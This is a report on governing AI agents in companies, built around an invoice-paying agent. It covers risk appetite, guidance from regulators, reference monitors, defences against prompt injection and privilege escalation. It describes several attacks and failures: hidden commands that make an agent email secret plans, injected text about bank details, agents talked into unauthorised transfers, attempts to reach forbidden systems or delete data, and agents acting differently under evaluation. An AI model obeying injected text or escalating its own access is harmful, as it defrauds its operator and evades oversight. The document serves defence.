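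The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) applied this reasoning to agents in May 2026. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies doubt that anyone can yet measure the risk well, because small changes in wording can change test results and agents may behave differently while being evaluated. Until standards and tests mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

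Under this advice, the manufacturer's invoice agent would probably lose its power to release payments of up to £5,000, because moving money is hard to describe as low-risk. It could still draft payments for a clerk. The agencies give no figure for "low", so the guidance would do little to settle a company's disagreement about a particular task.

Holding back on AI also has risks. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, since inaction can also end badly. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, notes in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that a bank that does not adopt AI may be less able to monitor fraud. Clinton warns that if security teams refuse employees' requests to use agents, the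 employees will connect them anyway, with no monitoring and generally no off switch. Refusing a request could therefore lead to more unaudited operations than approving it.

Precaution can still be justified despite this objection if organisations reserve it for losses that are both large and hard to reverse, and if they say when it will end. The Five Eyes guidance meets the first condition reasonably well, by calling for human approval before an agent deletes critical records or resets a system. It meets the second less well, because "until standards mature" gives no date or test. A company could be more specific by restricting the invoice agent to drafts for six months, then using the record of clerks' corrections to decide whether to let it release small payments. By then the agent might be running on a different model, and the company would have to decide whether the evidence about the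 old one still counted.

### Why zero is attractive anyway

People may also choose zero because of zero-risk bias, the preference for eliminating a small risk entirely over achieving a larger reduction elsewhere. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two plans would each have prevented six cases but left some at both sites. A third would have prevented all four cases at the smaller site but only one at the larger. Although this plan would have prevented one fewer case overall, 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

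Most respondents put the plan last, as the totals suggest they should, so the bias is common but far from universal. The survey was also about hypothetical sites, and nobody had to pay for the clean-up or live near it. There can also be sensible reasons to value a zero. A company that removes a hazard completely can stop monitoring it and no longer has to argue about whether the next incident is within the limit. The respondents may have had such a benefit in mind, although the question gave them only the numbers of cases.

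A board can easily make the same choice with agents. Suppose it has money for one project. Better controls on the payments agent would cut its policy bypasses from 80 a year to 50, while removing the calendar agent's access to outside guests would cut its bypasses from five a year to none. The first project prevents more harm unless a calendar bypass does at least six times as much harm as a payments bypass, but only the second lets the board report zero bypasses for an agent. A rule of zero tolerance for every agent doesn't help the board choose, because each agent violates the rule until its count reaches zero.

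### What security chiefs and regulators advise

Clinton argues that zero risk is the wrong aim for a security chief and that waiting for it "means waiting forever". The job, in Clinton's account, is to make the risk visible and bounded so that people with the authority to accept it can do so deliberately. Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed agent:

- What content does it read that an attacker could have written or altered?
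- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it do if it acted against the company's intentions?
- Can the company see what it does, and tell its actions from those of its users?

The questions resemble the terms of the cost model, but without numbers. Untrusted content raises p, and the agent's permissions affect both p and L. Clinton estimates damage by multiplying scope by severity, and asks, for example, whether the agent could reach one file or the whole organisation. The last question is not part of the formula, but the company cannot count violations without answering it. After working through the list, the team grants the narrowest capability that still completes the task, usually to a small group of users first. The team applied this method to an agent that helps Anthropic respond to security incidents, and was comfortable with the remaining risk.

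Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial reason to tell customers not to wait for zero risk. But Clinton's guide also contains absolute rules. An agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing, and all outgoing traffic should pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot reconfigure or bypass. Clinton rejects zero as a target for total risk but sets it for particular permissions and routes. The deletion and email cases support roughly the same conclusion.

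The UN Chief Executives Board's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2019) make a similar point about organisations in general, describing seeking zero risk as "prohibitively costly" and warning that a zero or very low appetite can lead to inaction and paralysis. For example, a relief agency that accepted no chance of theft would deliver no food to a war zone. Like NIST's warning, this leaves room for a narrow zero-tolerance limit, since the agency can refuse to let an AI agent change a supplier's bank account and still deliver the food.

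The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lets each institution set its own tolerance level. Its June consultation draft said that boards should consider AI when they set risk appetite and tolerance, and that they could list prohibited uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Controls on other uses should be proportionate to their risk and importance. The FSB published its final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve voluntary practices and includes a case study from a large life insurer. In the insurer's tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

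The final version is firmer on agents than the draft. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with closer oversight where the risk is higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and told firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A bank that had planned to copy its tolerance for staff misconduct into its AI policy would need to reconsider.

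In its July response to the consultation, JPMorganChase objected to the "synthetic employees" label and proposed sorting an agent's actions by their consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. Some actions would be "prohibited outright", some would need approval from one or two people, and others would need only additional controls. The bank asked the Board not to require the same controls for every agent. Under a scheme like this, a company has to justify zero tolerance separately for each action. It could readily do so for the invoice agent changing bank details, because the loss is large, a clerk can do the job instead and the permission is easy to remove. Zero tolerance for late-payment reminders that break the style guide would be much harder to justify, although both are policy bypasses.

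## Enforcing policy on an agent's actions

If the manufacturer instructs its invoice agent never to change a supplier's bank details, a well-trained model will usually comply, but the instruction can't block a forbidden request that the model outputs anyway. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, that had been told not to leak data. When asked to summarise a document containing hidden commands, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. The paper also tested three setups in which software outside the model checked the agent's actions. In five trials of each, no plans leaked and the agent completed its ordinary task every time.

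### The enforcement point

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that every action must pass and that can refuse it. Because the model acts only through ordinary software, engineers can check each request before the software carries it out. For one payment, the sequence might run as follows:

1. The model outputs a request to pay a supplier £4,200 against a particular invoice.
2. The software around the model holds the request and sends it to the enforcement point, together with the agent's credential and the identifier of its task.
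3. The enforcement point checks identity. The credential must belong to the invoice agent, and nobody may have suspended it.
4. It checks the task. The written task grant must include releasing payments.
5. It checks the rules. The amount must be within the limit, and the invoice must match a purchase order.
6. It allows the payment, refuses it, or escalates it, which means holding the payment until a person decides.

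Agents can still complete a task after software refuses one of their actions. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that assess drug safety and need a supervisor's approval before reading a government database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents read the database 40 times without approval over 15 runs. With enforcement, the software refused unapproved requests and told the agents why, and they then obtained approval and tried again. Unauthorised reads fell to zero and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds, up from 59.

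The enforcement point can fail. If it fails closed, the invoice agent stops paying suppliers until someone repairs the enforcement point, and if it fails open, the agent keeps paying without checks. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. A company that accepts no completed violations has the same reason to fail closed, but should expect some late payments.

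Security engineers call this kind of component a reference monitor. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's classic requirements are that the monitor is always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means no action can take effect without passing the monitor. The manufacturer would fail this requirement if its agent could also make payments through the bank's website. "Tamper-proof" means the agent cannot change the monitor or its rules, so the rules cannot be stored in a folder that the agent can edit. "Small enough to verify" means people can examine the whole component and establish that it is correct. A large language model acting as the checker does not meet this requirement, however well it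 performs in tests.

Anderson wanted more than tests for a practical reason. The Air Force already employed teams of experts to break into its systems, but their success depended heavily on who was on the team. If a team failed to get in, the owner still did not know whether the system was secure. Anderson also warned that a system designed without security has little chance of being made secure later. That warning applies to companies now fitting controls around agents they already use.

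### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows the steps so far. It does not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done if it had received different information. Schneider proved that a monitor limited in this way can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

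- Someone can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Let P(σ) mean that the run σ complies, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. The second condition is that if P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The third is that if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

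One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file. It allows messages until the program reads one, then stops the program the first time it tries to send a message.

A rule against leaking information is harder to enforce. Whether a confidential price influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written if the price had been different, and the monitor observes only what the agent actually wrote. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent leaks really enforce a stricter rule. One such rule, the ban on sending after reading, prevents the leak but also blocks a harmless email about a delivery time.

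The table applies the result to rules the manufacturer might want.

| Rule for the invoice agent | Exactly enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never call the delete function | Yes | The forbidden request is a definite step. |
| Never release more than £5,000 without a recorded approval | Yes | The monitor can see the amount and the approval before the payment. |
| Never pay one supplier more than £5,000 in a day without a recorded approval | Yes | The monitor can keep a running total. |
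| Never let confidential prices influence an outside email | No | The answer depends on what the agent would otherwise have written. |
| Answer every supplier eventually | No | However long a supplier has waited, the answer could still come. |
| Act only within the purpose of the task | No | No list of visible steps defines the purpose. |

The limit on the daily total would catch an agent that splits an £8,000 invoice into two £4,000 payments on the same day, which a limit on single payments would miss. A five-day deadline makes the rule about answering suppliers easier to check, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. A monitor that can only stop the agent still couldn't enforce the deadline, because stopping the agent does not send the reply. This is consistent with Schneider's result, which shows that the conditions are necessary for a monitor to enforce a rule, not that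 they are sufficient.

The rule about purpose fails for a different reason. A violation may well happen at a definite step, such as a particular payment, but a program has no reliable test to apply to that step, because the same payment can serve the task on one day and exceed it on another.

### A payment that every component permits

OpenAI's example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription depends on this kind of rule. Suppose the renewal costs £1,200 a year. The agent's credential is valid, so the payment system accepts the request. The vendor is in the supplier file. The amount is well below £5,000, so no approval rule applies. Each component works as designed, and the payment goes through. The company now has a contract for another year that nobody with authority to sign contracts agreed to.

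In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would refer the renewal to a manager, and conventional software would stop. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task, requiring independent approval for new commitments, and placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

The manufacturer could do this by replacing the rule about purpose with a rule that the payment system releases money only against an invoice that matches an existing purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the system would hold the payment for a manager, while routine invoices would go through without delay.

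A monitor can enforce the new rule exactly, but the rule only approximates what the company wants. It would hold up a legitimate courier charge that nobody had ordered in advance. It would also let the renewal through if someone had once raised a broad purchase order for "office software". The company could then report zero violations even though that renewal went through, so it would also need to review a sample of permitted payments to see whether the rule still matches its intention.

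### Three designs from 2026

The simplest of three recent designs checks each request separately. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a signed "passport" that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each action, the software refuses the request if the passport is inactive or does not list the capability, if no policy exists for that capability, or if the request breaks any rule. It then escalates requests that need approval and allows the rest. The same request under the same passport and policy always gets the same answer. In a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

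Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, also reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. However, the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, which weakens the comparison. The result supports the claim that persuading the model did not get anyone past the check, but it does not show how many fraudulent payments would get through a policy that also allowed useful ones.

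This version's reference software does not yet implement escalation, so the manufacturer must build the approval step itself. This version also checks each request separately, so it cannot limit the total of several payments.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, takes history into account by keeping a graph that links each message, tool request and result to everything that may have influenced it. The policy is written in Datalog, a language for logical rules about data. One rule blocks an email from leaving the organisation if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, but not if it depends on only one of them.

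FORGE was also tested on simulated customer service, where agents handle bookings, refunds and cancellations under hundreds of lines of company rules. Across three models, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Enforcement can raise success because breaking a rule in these tests often means failing the task, and a refusal with a reason gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake.

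FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about the agent's history. Even then, the guarantee covers only the policy as written. A language model can translate a company's ordinary rules into Datalog, but it may omit a clause or misstate a condition, so people have to check the translation.

An agent using a computer's command line can issue one short command that starts a program that reads files and contacts other computers. A monitor that reads only the command may not detect what the program will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records what the command reads, writes and tries to send. It applies the changes only if the policy permits them, and otherwise discards them.

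Tether also labels files and carries the labels along when data moves. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report to an outside website. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report, which changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. As a precaution, if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if none did.

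Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two sets of software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention, so a company might consider many of the blocks correct.

The test made a perfect score easier to achieve because the researchers included only runs whose every action Tether could trace and model, and refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. They also classified 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as requiring a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to code it has permission to edit.

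The researchers used a proof checker to establish that their policy keeps secret data on the local machine in runs of any length. The proof covers the policy but not the software that works out what each command did. An AI agent they set to attack an early version of the whole system succeeded 40% of the time. The rate fell to zero after they fixed the faults over three iterations. The policy also took substantial work to write, with 24 rules and many exceptions. They note that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop.

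### Probabilities in place of rules

Many companies would like a monitor that also handles doubtful cases, by estimating how likely an action is to break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues propose that each policy produce a number between 0 and 1. The number depends on the agent, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes and what other agents in the organisation have done. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the numbers from the separate policies, the chance that the action breaks at least one is

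v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The formula treats the policies as independent. Depending on v, the system lets the action proceed, pauses it for advice or approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

Suppose 50 policies each give a payment a 2% chance of being a violation. The combined score is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so the system might block a payment that no single policy would have blocked. If several policies' scores depend on the same feature, such as a new supplier, the formula counts that feature once for each policy.

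The larger problem is calibration. About 70% of the actions that a policy scores at 0.7 should turn out to be violations. Checking this requires a large collection of past actions that people have labelled as violations or not. Kaptein and colleagues say that no large enough collection exists yet, and they call calibration the central open problem. The system they describe, from a company where two of them work, treats its scores as severity ratings instead. A severity of 0.7 can help a manager decide what to look at first, but the company cannot use it to calculate how many violations to expect.

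*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates an agent's run into a graph of facts and rules so that software can analyze the run as a whole. Better calculation helps, but the result cannot be more reliable than the probabilities that go into it.

Kaptein and colleagues propose that an organisation set a budget for the expected number of tasks that end in a violation. With a budget of zero, the system would have to stop every task with a score above zero, which could mean nearly all of them. An organisation with zero tolerance can avoid this by using exact rules to prohibit actions and using scores only to choose which other actions a person should review.

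### Guarantees against prompt injection

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, guards against prompt injection by keeping the user's instructions apart from untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security policy before each tool call.

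For the manufacturer, the program might have the second model extract the supplier's name, the amount and the order number from an invoice. The program would then take the bank details from the supplier file, compare the amount with the purchase order and request the payment. A hidden line about a new bank account would have no effect, because the program never takes bank details from the invoice. The design guarantees that text in the invoice cannot add steps to the program, but the fraudster could still get the second model to extract false information, such as a wrong amount, so the comparison with the purchase order remains necessary.

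Researchers often measure such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite that began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems of several agents, where one agent can pass an injected instruction to another. It describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest and predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

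Palumbo and colleagues found a greater downside to the policies they ran on FORGE. The table gives their results for an agent built on GPT-4o. Every setup except the one in the first row repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the test suite.

| Setup | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.0% | 25.2% |
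| Repeating the user's request | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Also limiting the agent to tools a model selects for the task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Also checking where each action's details came from (FORGE) | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Also applying the stricter policy from FIDES, an earlier design | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The FIDES policy prohibits consequential actions once untrusted content enters the agent's context. This would prevent an invoice-paying agent from doing most of its job, since every invoice comes from outside. FORGE's own policy checks only whether the user requested the effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. Agents complete almost twice as many tasks under this policy, and attackers succeed only slightly more often.

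Some of the successes in the table are attempts that the monitor blocked, because the test suite can count an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful action. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded those cases, the success rate for FORGE's own policy fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, or roughly ten of 4,745 attacked runs. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check. A company that lets people act on an agent's answers would therefore have to enforce its policy on those answers as well as on the agent's actions.

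These rates are for a 2024 model under a standard attack. A newer model would probably follow injected instructions less often, but an attacker who studied a company's defences might succeed more often. In either case, the monitor would still block any action that it always blocks.

### Rules that need judgement

Some rules leave no choice but to judge each case. A ban on misleading suppliers, for example, requires someone to read the emails, and at scale that someone is likely to be another language model. Suppose a company's agents perform 1 million actions, of which 100 are violations that only judgement can detect. A checker catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate actions. The expected results are:

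- violations caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- violations missed: 100 × 0.01 = 1
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about 2% of the alarms are real, because legitimate actions so heavily outnumber violations. If a person spends three minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 255 hours. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time, which gives reviewers little reason to keep reading. Kaptein and colleagues warn that people who face too much context under time pressure may only rubber-stamp what they review. If the company instead blocks every flagged action, it refuses about 5,000 legitimate ones.

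Even this checker would probably miss some violations. If it catches each violation independently, the chance that it catches all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The company could make the checker stricter, but that usually causes more false alarms. If a stricter setting caught 99.9% of violations and flagged 5% of legitimate actions, the company would expect one miss in every 10 million actions and about 50,000 false alarms in every million.

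A rate of 99% looks optimistic for a rule that an attacker is trying to break. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model checker in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacking runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. With the researchers' full policy, false alarms fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. Its verdict on the same run could also vary. These rates apply to whole runs with many actions each, so they can't be used directly in the calculation above.

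A company can reduce the burden by applying exact rules first. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for explicitly restricted behaviour and language models for ambiguous actions, but does not test this division. Suppose the company can rewrite part of its policy as exact rules that settle 950,000 of the million actions and block 80 of the 100 violations. The checker then receives the other 50,000 actions, which include 20 violations. At its original error rates, it would miss 0.2 violations on average and raise about 250 false alarms. Those rates would probably get worse, though, because the remaining cases are the hard ones.

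OpenAI advises never using a checker that only gives a judgement as the sole protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The manufacturer can avoid relying on such a judgement for changes to a supplier's bank details by not giving the agent permission to make them.

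## Preventing privilege escalation

An enforcement point checks each request against the agent's permissions, so its protection depends on how well those permissions are chosen. The manufacturer's invoice agent has no permission to change a supplier's bank details, but it may still be able to get them changed through a combination of permissions that look harmless individually.

### The permission table

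Computer scientists represent permissions as a table, with a row for each person or program that can act and a column for each thing they can act on. Each cell lists what that person or program may do to that thing. A program can have a column as well as a row, because one program may have rights over another.

Suppose the manufacturer also runs an onboarding agent, which enters suppliers' bank details after a clerk has confirmed them by phone. On Monday an engineer lets the onboarding agent edit the supplier file. On Thursday another engineer lets the invoice agent assign tasks to the onboarding agent, because he is tired of invoices stalling over missing tax numbers.

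| | Supplier file | Payment system | Onboarding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, edit | prepare payments | assign tasks |
| Invoice agent | read | release up to £5,000 | assign tasks (added Thursday) |
| Onboarding agent | read, edit (added Monday) | none | none |

Monday's grant lets the onboarding agent change suppliers' bank details, which is harmless as long as only clerks assign its tasks. Thursday's grant lets the invoice agent assign it tasks too, which would be harmless if the onboarding agent could only look up tax numbers. With both grants in place, the invoice agent, which reads whatever fraudsters send, can have a supplier's bank details changed. An auditor who checks the invoice agent's rights over the supplier file will still find only read access, because the onboarding agent makes the change.

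*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two phone apps, one that can read a user's email password and another that can use the internet. If the first passes the password to the second, together they can send it to a stranger, which neither could do alone. FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, an entry in a risk catalogue for financial firms, warns that an agent could combine several read-only services to assemble information it should not have.

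### Why no procedure can check every system

The manufacturer would like a program that takes the table and the rules for changing it and reports whether a right can ever reach someone who should not have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can do this for every system.

In their model, the table changes only through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys accounts and files. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. Leaks are often intended, as when the owner of a file shares it, so the analyst first removes from the table the people trusted not to pass the right on, then checks whether the right can still leak.

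The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. It uses a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Harrison and colleagues translate the machine into permissions:

- Each cell of the tape becomes an account, and each account owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the account holds over itself.
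- The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the account at the machine's current position.
- Each move becomes a command that tests for these rights and replaces them. If the machine runs past the end of the tape so far, the command creates a new account.

One particular right represents the machine's final state, and it enters the table only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no program can do.

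Nobody would design a company's permissions this way, and some real systems can be checked despite the result. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and confirmed that the impossibility holds for more intuitive definitions of a leak too. They also describe a small system that anyone can check. An account called alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants the read right requires the giver to hold it already. Since nobody holds it, nobody can ever gain it, however many commands run.

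Researchers have looked for whole classes of system that a procedure can check.

| Permission system | Can one procedure check every case? |
|---|---|
| Any commands, with no limit on new accounts and files | No |
| Any commands, but no new accounts or files | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Only one change per command | Yes, but the rules are too limited for most real systems |
| Take-grant | Yes, quickly |

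Forbidding new accounts and files helps in principle because it leaves a finite number of possible tables. But a table with 10 rows, 20 columns and three kinds of right has 600 entries that can each be present or absent, so more than 10¹⁸⁰ tables are possible. Limiting each command to one change rules out ordinary commands, such as one that creates a file and makes its creator the owner.

The take-grant model is more useful. It represents permissions as a network of links and allows only four kinds of change. An account with a "take" link to another can acquire any right the other holds. An account with a "grant" link to another can give it any right of its own. Accounts can also create new accounts or files and give up rights. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) showed that a program can check for leaks in time proportional to the size of the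 network. In the simplest version, where the network contains only accounts, a right can spread to an account exactly when another account already holds it and an unbroken chain of take or grant links joins the two. The links can point in either direction because the model assumes that the accounts cooperate.

The manufacturer could treat permission to assign tasks as a take link. The check would then show that the invoice agent can gain the right to edit the supplier file through the onboarding agent. The second engineer could have run this check before Thursday's change.

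### What a proof leaves out

A company can therefore prove that escalation is impossible only if it keeps its permissions simple enough to check. In practice, agents cannot create accounts, grant rights or assign tasks, except in ways the checking method allows for. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends banning agents from changing their own privileges. This helps, but it would not have stopped the invoice agent, whose own privileges never changed.

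A valid proof covers only the table, not the software that is supposed to follow it. If a bug in the supplier system lets any account edit the file, the invoice agent can change bank details even though the table is correct and the proof holds. The table can also omit rights, such as those the invoice agent would gain from an administrator's password in an old email.

Gaps in access control are common. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reports a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without checking who was calling. Some of these may have been meant for public use. But all 119 tested servers that used OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access, had at least one flaw in how they checked identity.

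*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt an action outside a fixed set of permissions. This is another reason to set the limit at zero completed violations rather than zero attempts.

### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program misuses a right it is supposed to have. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use, so engineers had given it permission to write files in its home directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer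 had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Tymshare could have made the compiler refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers had legitimate reasons to write there. Engineers tried letting the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart.

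Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer who had no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so typing the file's name would have no effect.

An AI agent that uses a person's credentials is in the compiler's position, and it may also take instructions from anything it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a possible case in which an employee asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the employee asked only for a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes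 through. The payment system can confirm which account is calling but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

Users can also gain access they lack by instructing an agent that has it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs access for administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee sees data they are not permitted to see. The remedy is to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

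An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get around the restriction by asking another agent that has it. This can work because developers generally do not train models to question whether the sender of a prompt has the authority to send it, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute.

### Giving agents less to misuse

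Least privilege means granting only the access that the task needs. The invoice agent needs tax numbers, so the second engineer could have given it a form that requests one, instead of permission to assign the onboarding agent any task.

Preventing privilege escalation is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent chooses its own steps. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that has to write a report from confidential records. It could work on the company's own computer or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly are still excessive, because the agent could write the report without disclosing the records. The company should therefore decide which specific effects it will allow before the agent makes a plan. If the agent may send a summary only to Alice, an enforcement point can block the message if hidden text leads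 the agent to copy in Bob. If the permission also covers Bob, the attacker can choose which of them receives it.

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. An attacker can use a stolen year-long key until someone notices, whereas a token might expire after 15 minutes. But an agent, or a thief using its token, can make many payments in that time, so the manufacturer would still need its £20,000 limit on the running total. Expiry also doesn't protect data that has already left the manufacturer's systems.

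When one agent passes work to another, the second should get no more authority than the first had. If C is the set of effects that the first agent may cause and C′ is the set it passes on, the rule is

C′ ⊆ C

The second agent must also inherit every condition on the first agent's authority, though the first may add more. Suppose the finance director lets the invoice agent pay approved invoices of up to £5,000 until Friday. The invoice agent could let a helper pay one supplier up to £1,000 today, but it could not extend the deadline to Monday. Since each step can only remove authority, no agent in the chain can exceed what the finance director allowed.

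Wei and Xiong prove this under assumptions that engineers must satisfy. An enforcement point must check every credential, and each credential must state the actual limits. If the helper's token contains only the word "payments", the next system can't enforce the £1,000 limit. These checks can be fast. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on one such design, in which verifying each step took about 0.22 milliseconds.

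The rule alone does not limit totals. If the invoice agent may spend £20,000 and gives two helpers permission to spend £20,000 each, neither helper has more authority than the invoice agent, but together they can spend £40,000. To prevent this, each helper has to reserve money from one shared balance before it pays.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of requests. In the manufacturer's table, the clerk and the onboarding agent can both edit the supplier file, so the onboarding agent may make a change that the clerk requests. The invoice agent can only read the file, so its request to change bank details fails. The rule works only if the onboarding agent's software passes on the identity of whoever made the request. It also prevents an agent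 from getting legitimate help from another agent with different permissions.

Companies can also keep credentials where the agent cannot read them. Clinton describes how Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. When it runs remotely, the agent works in a temporary sandbox that never contains the tokens for the systems it uses. It sends each request to a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that adds the token and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot steal the tokens. The attacker can still send requests through the proxy, however, so this does not protect against a confused deputy.

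### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Anthropic had taken many of these precautions with an agent it built to help with security incidents. Before the agent existed, an engineer woken at 2 a.m. had to open a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service, bring in the right people and document everything during the incident. The agent took over much of this work, using three tools that let it read logs from Anthropic's live systems, use Slack and draft a post-incident review.

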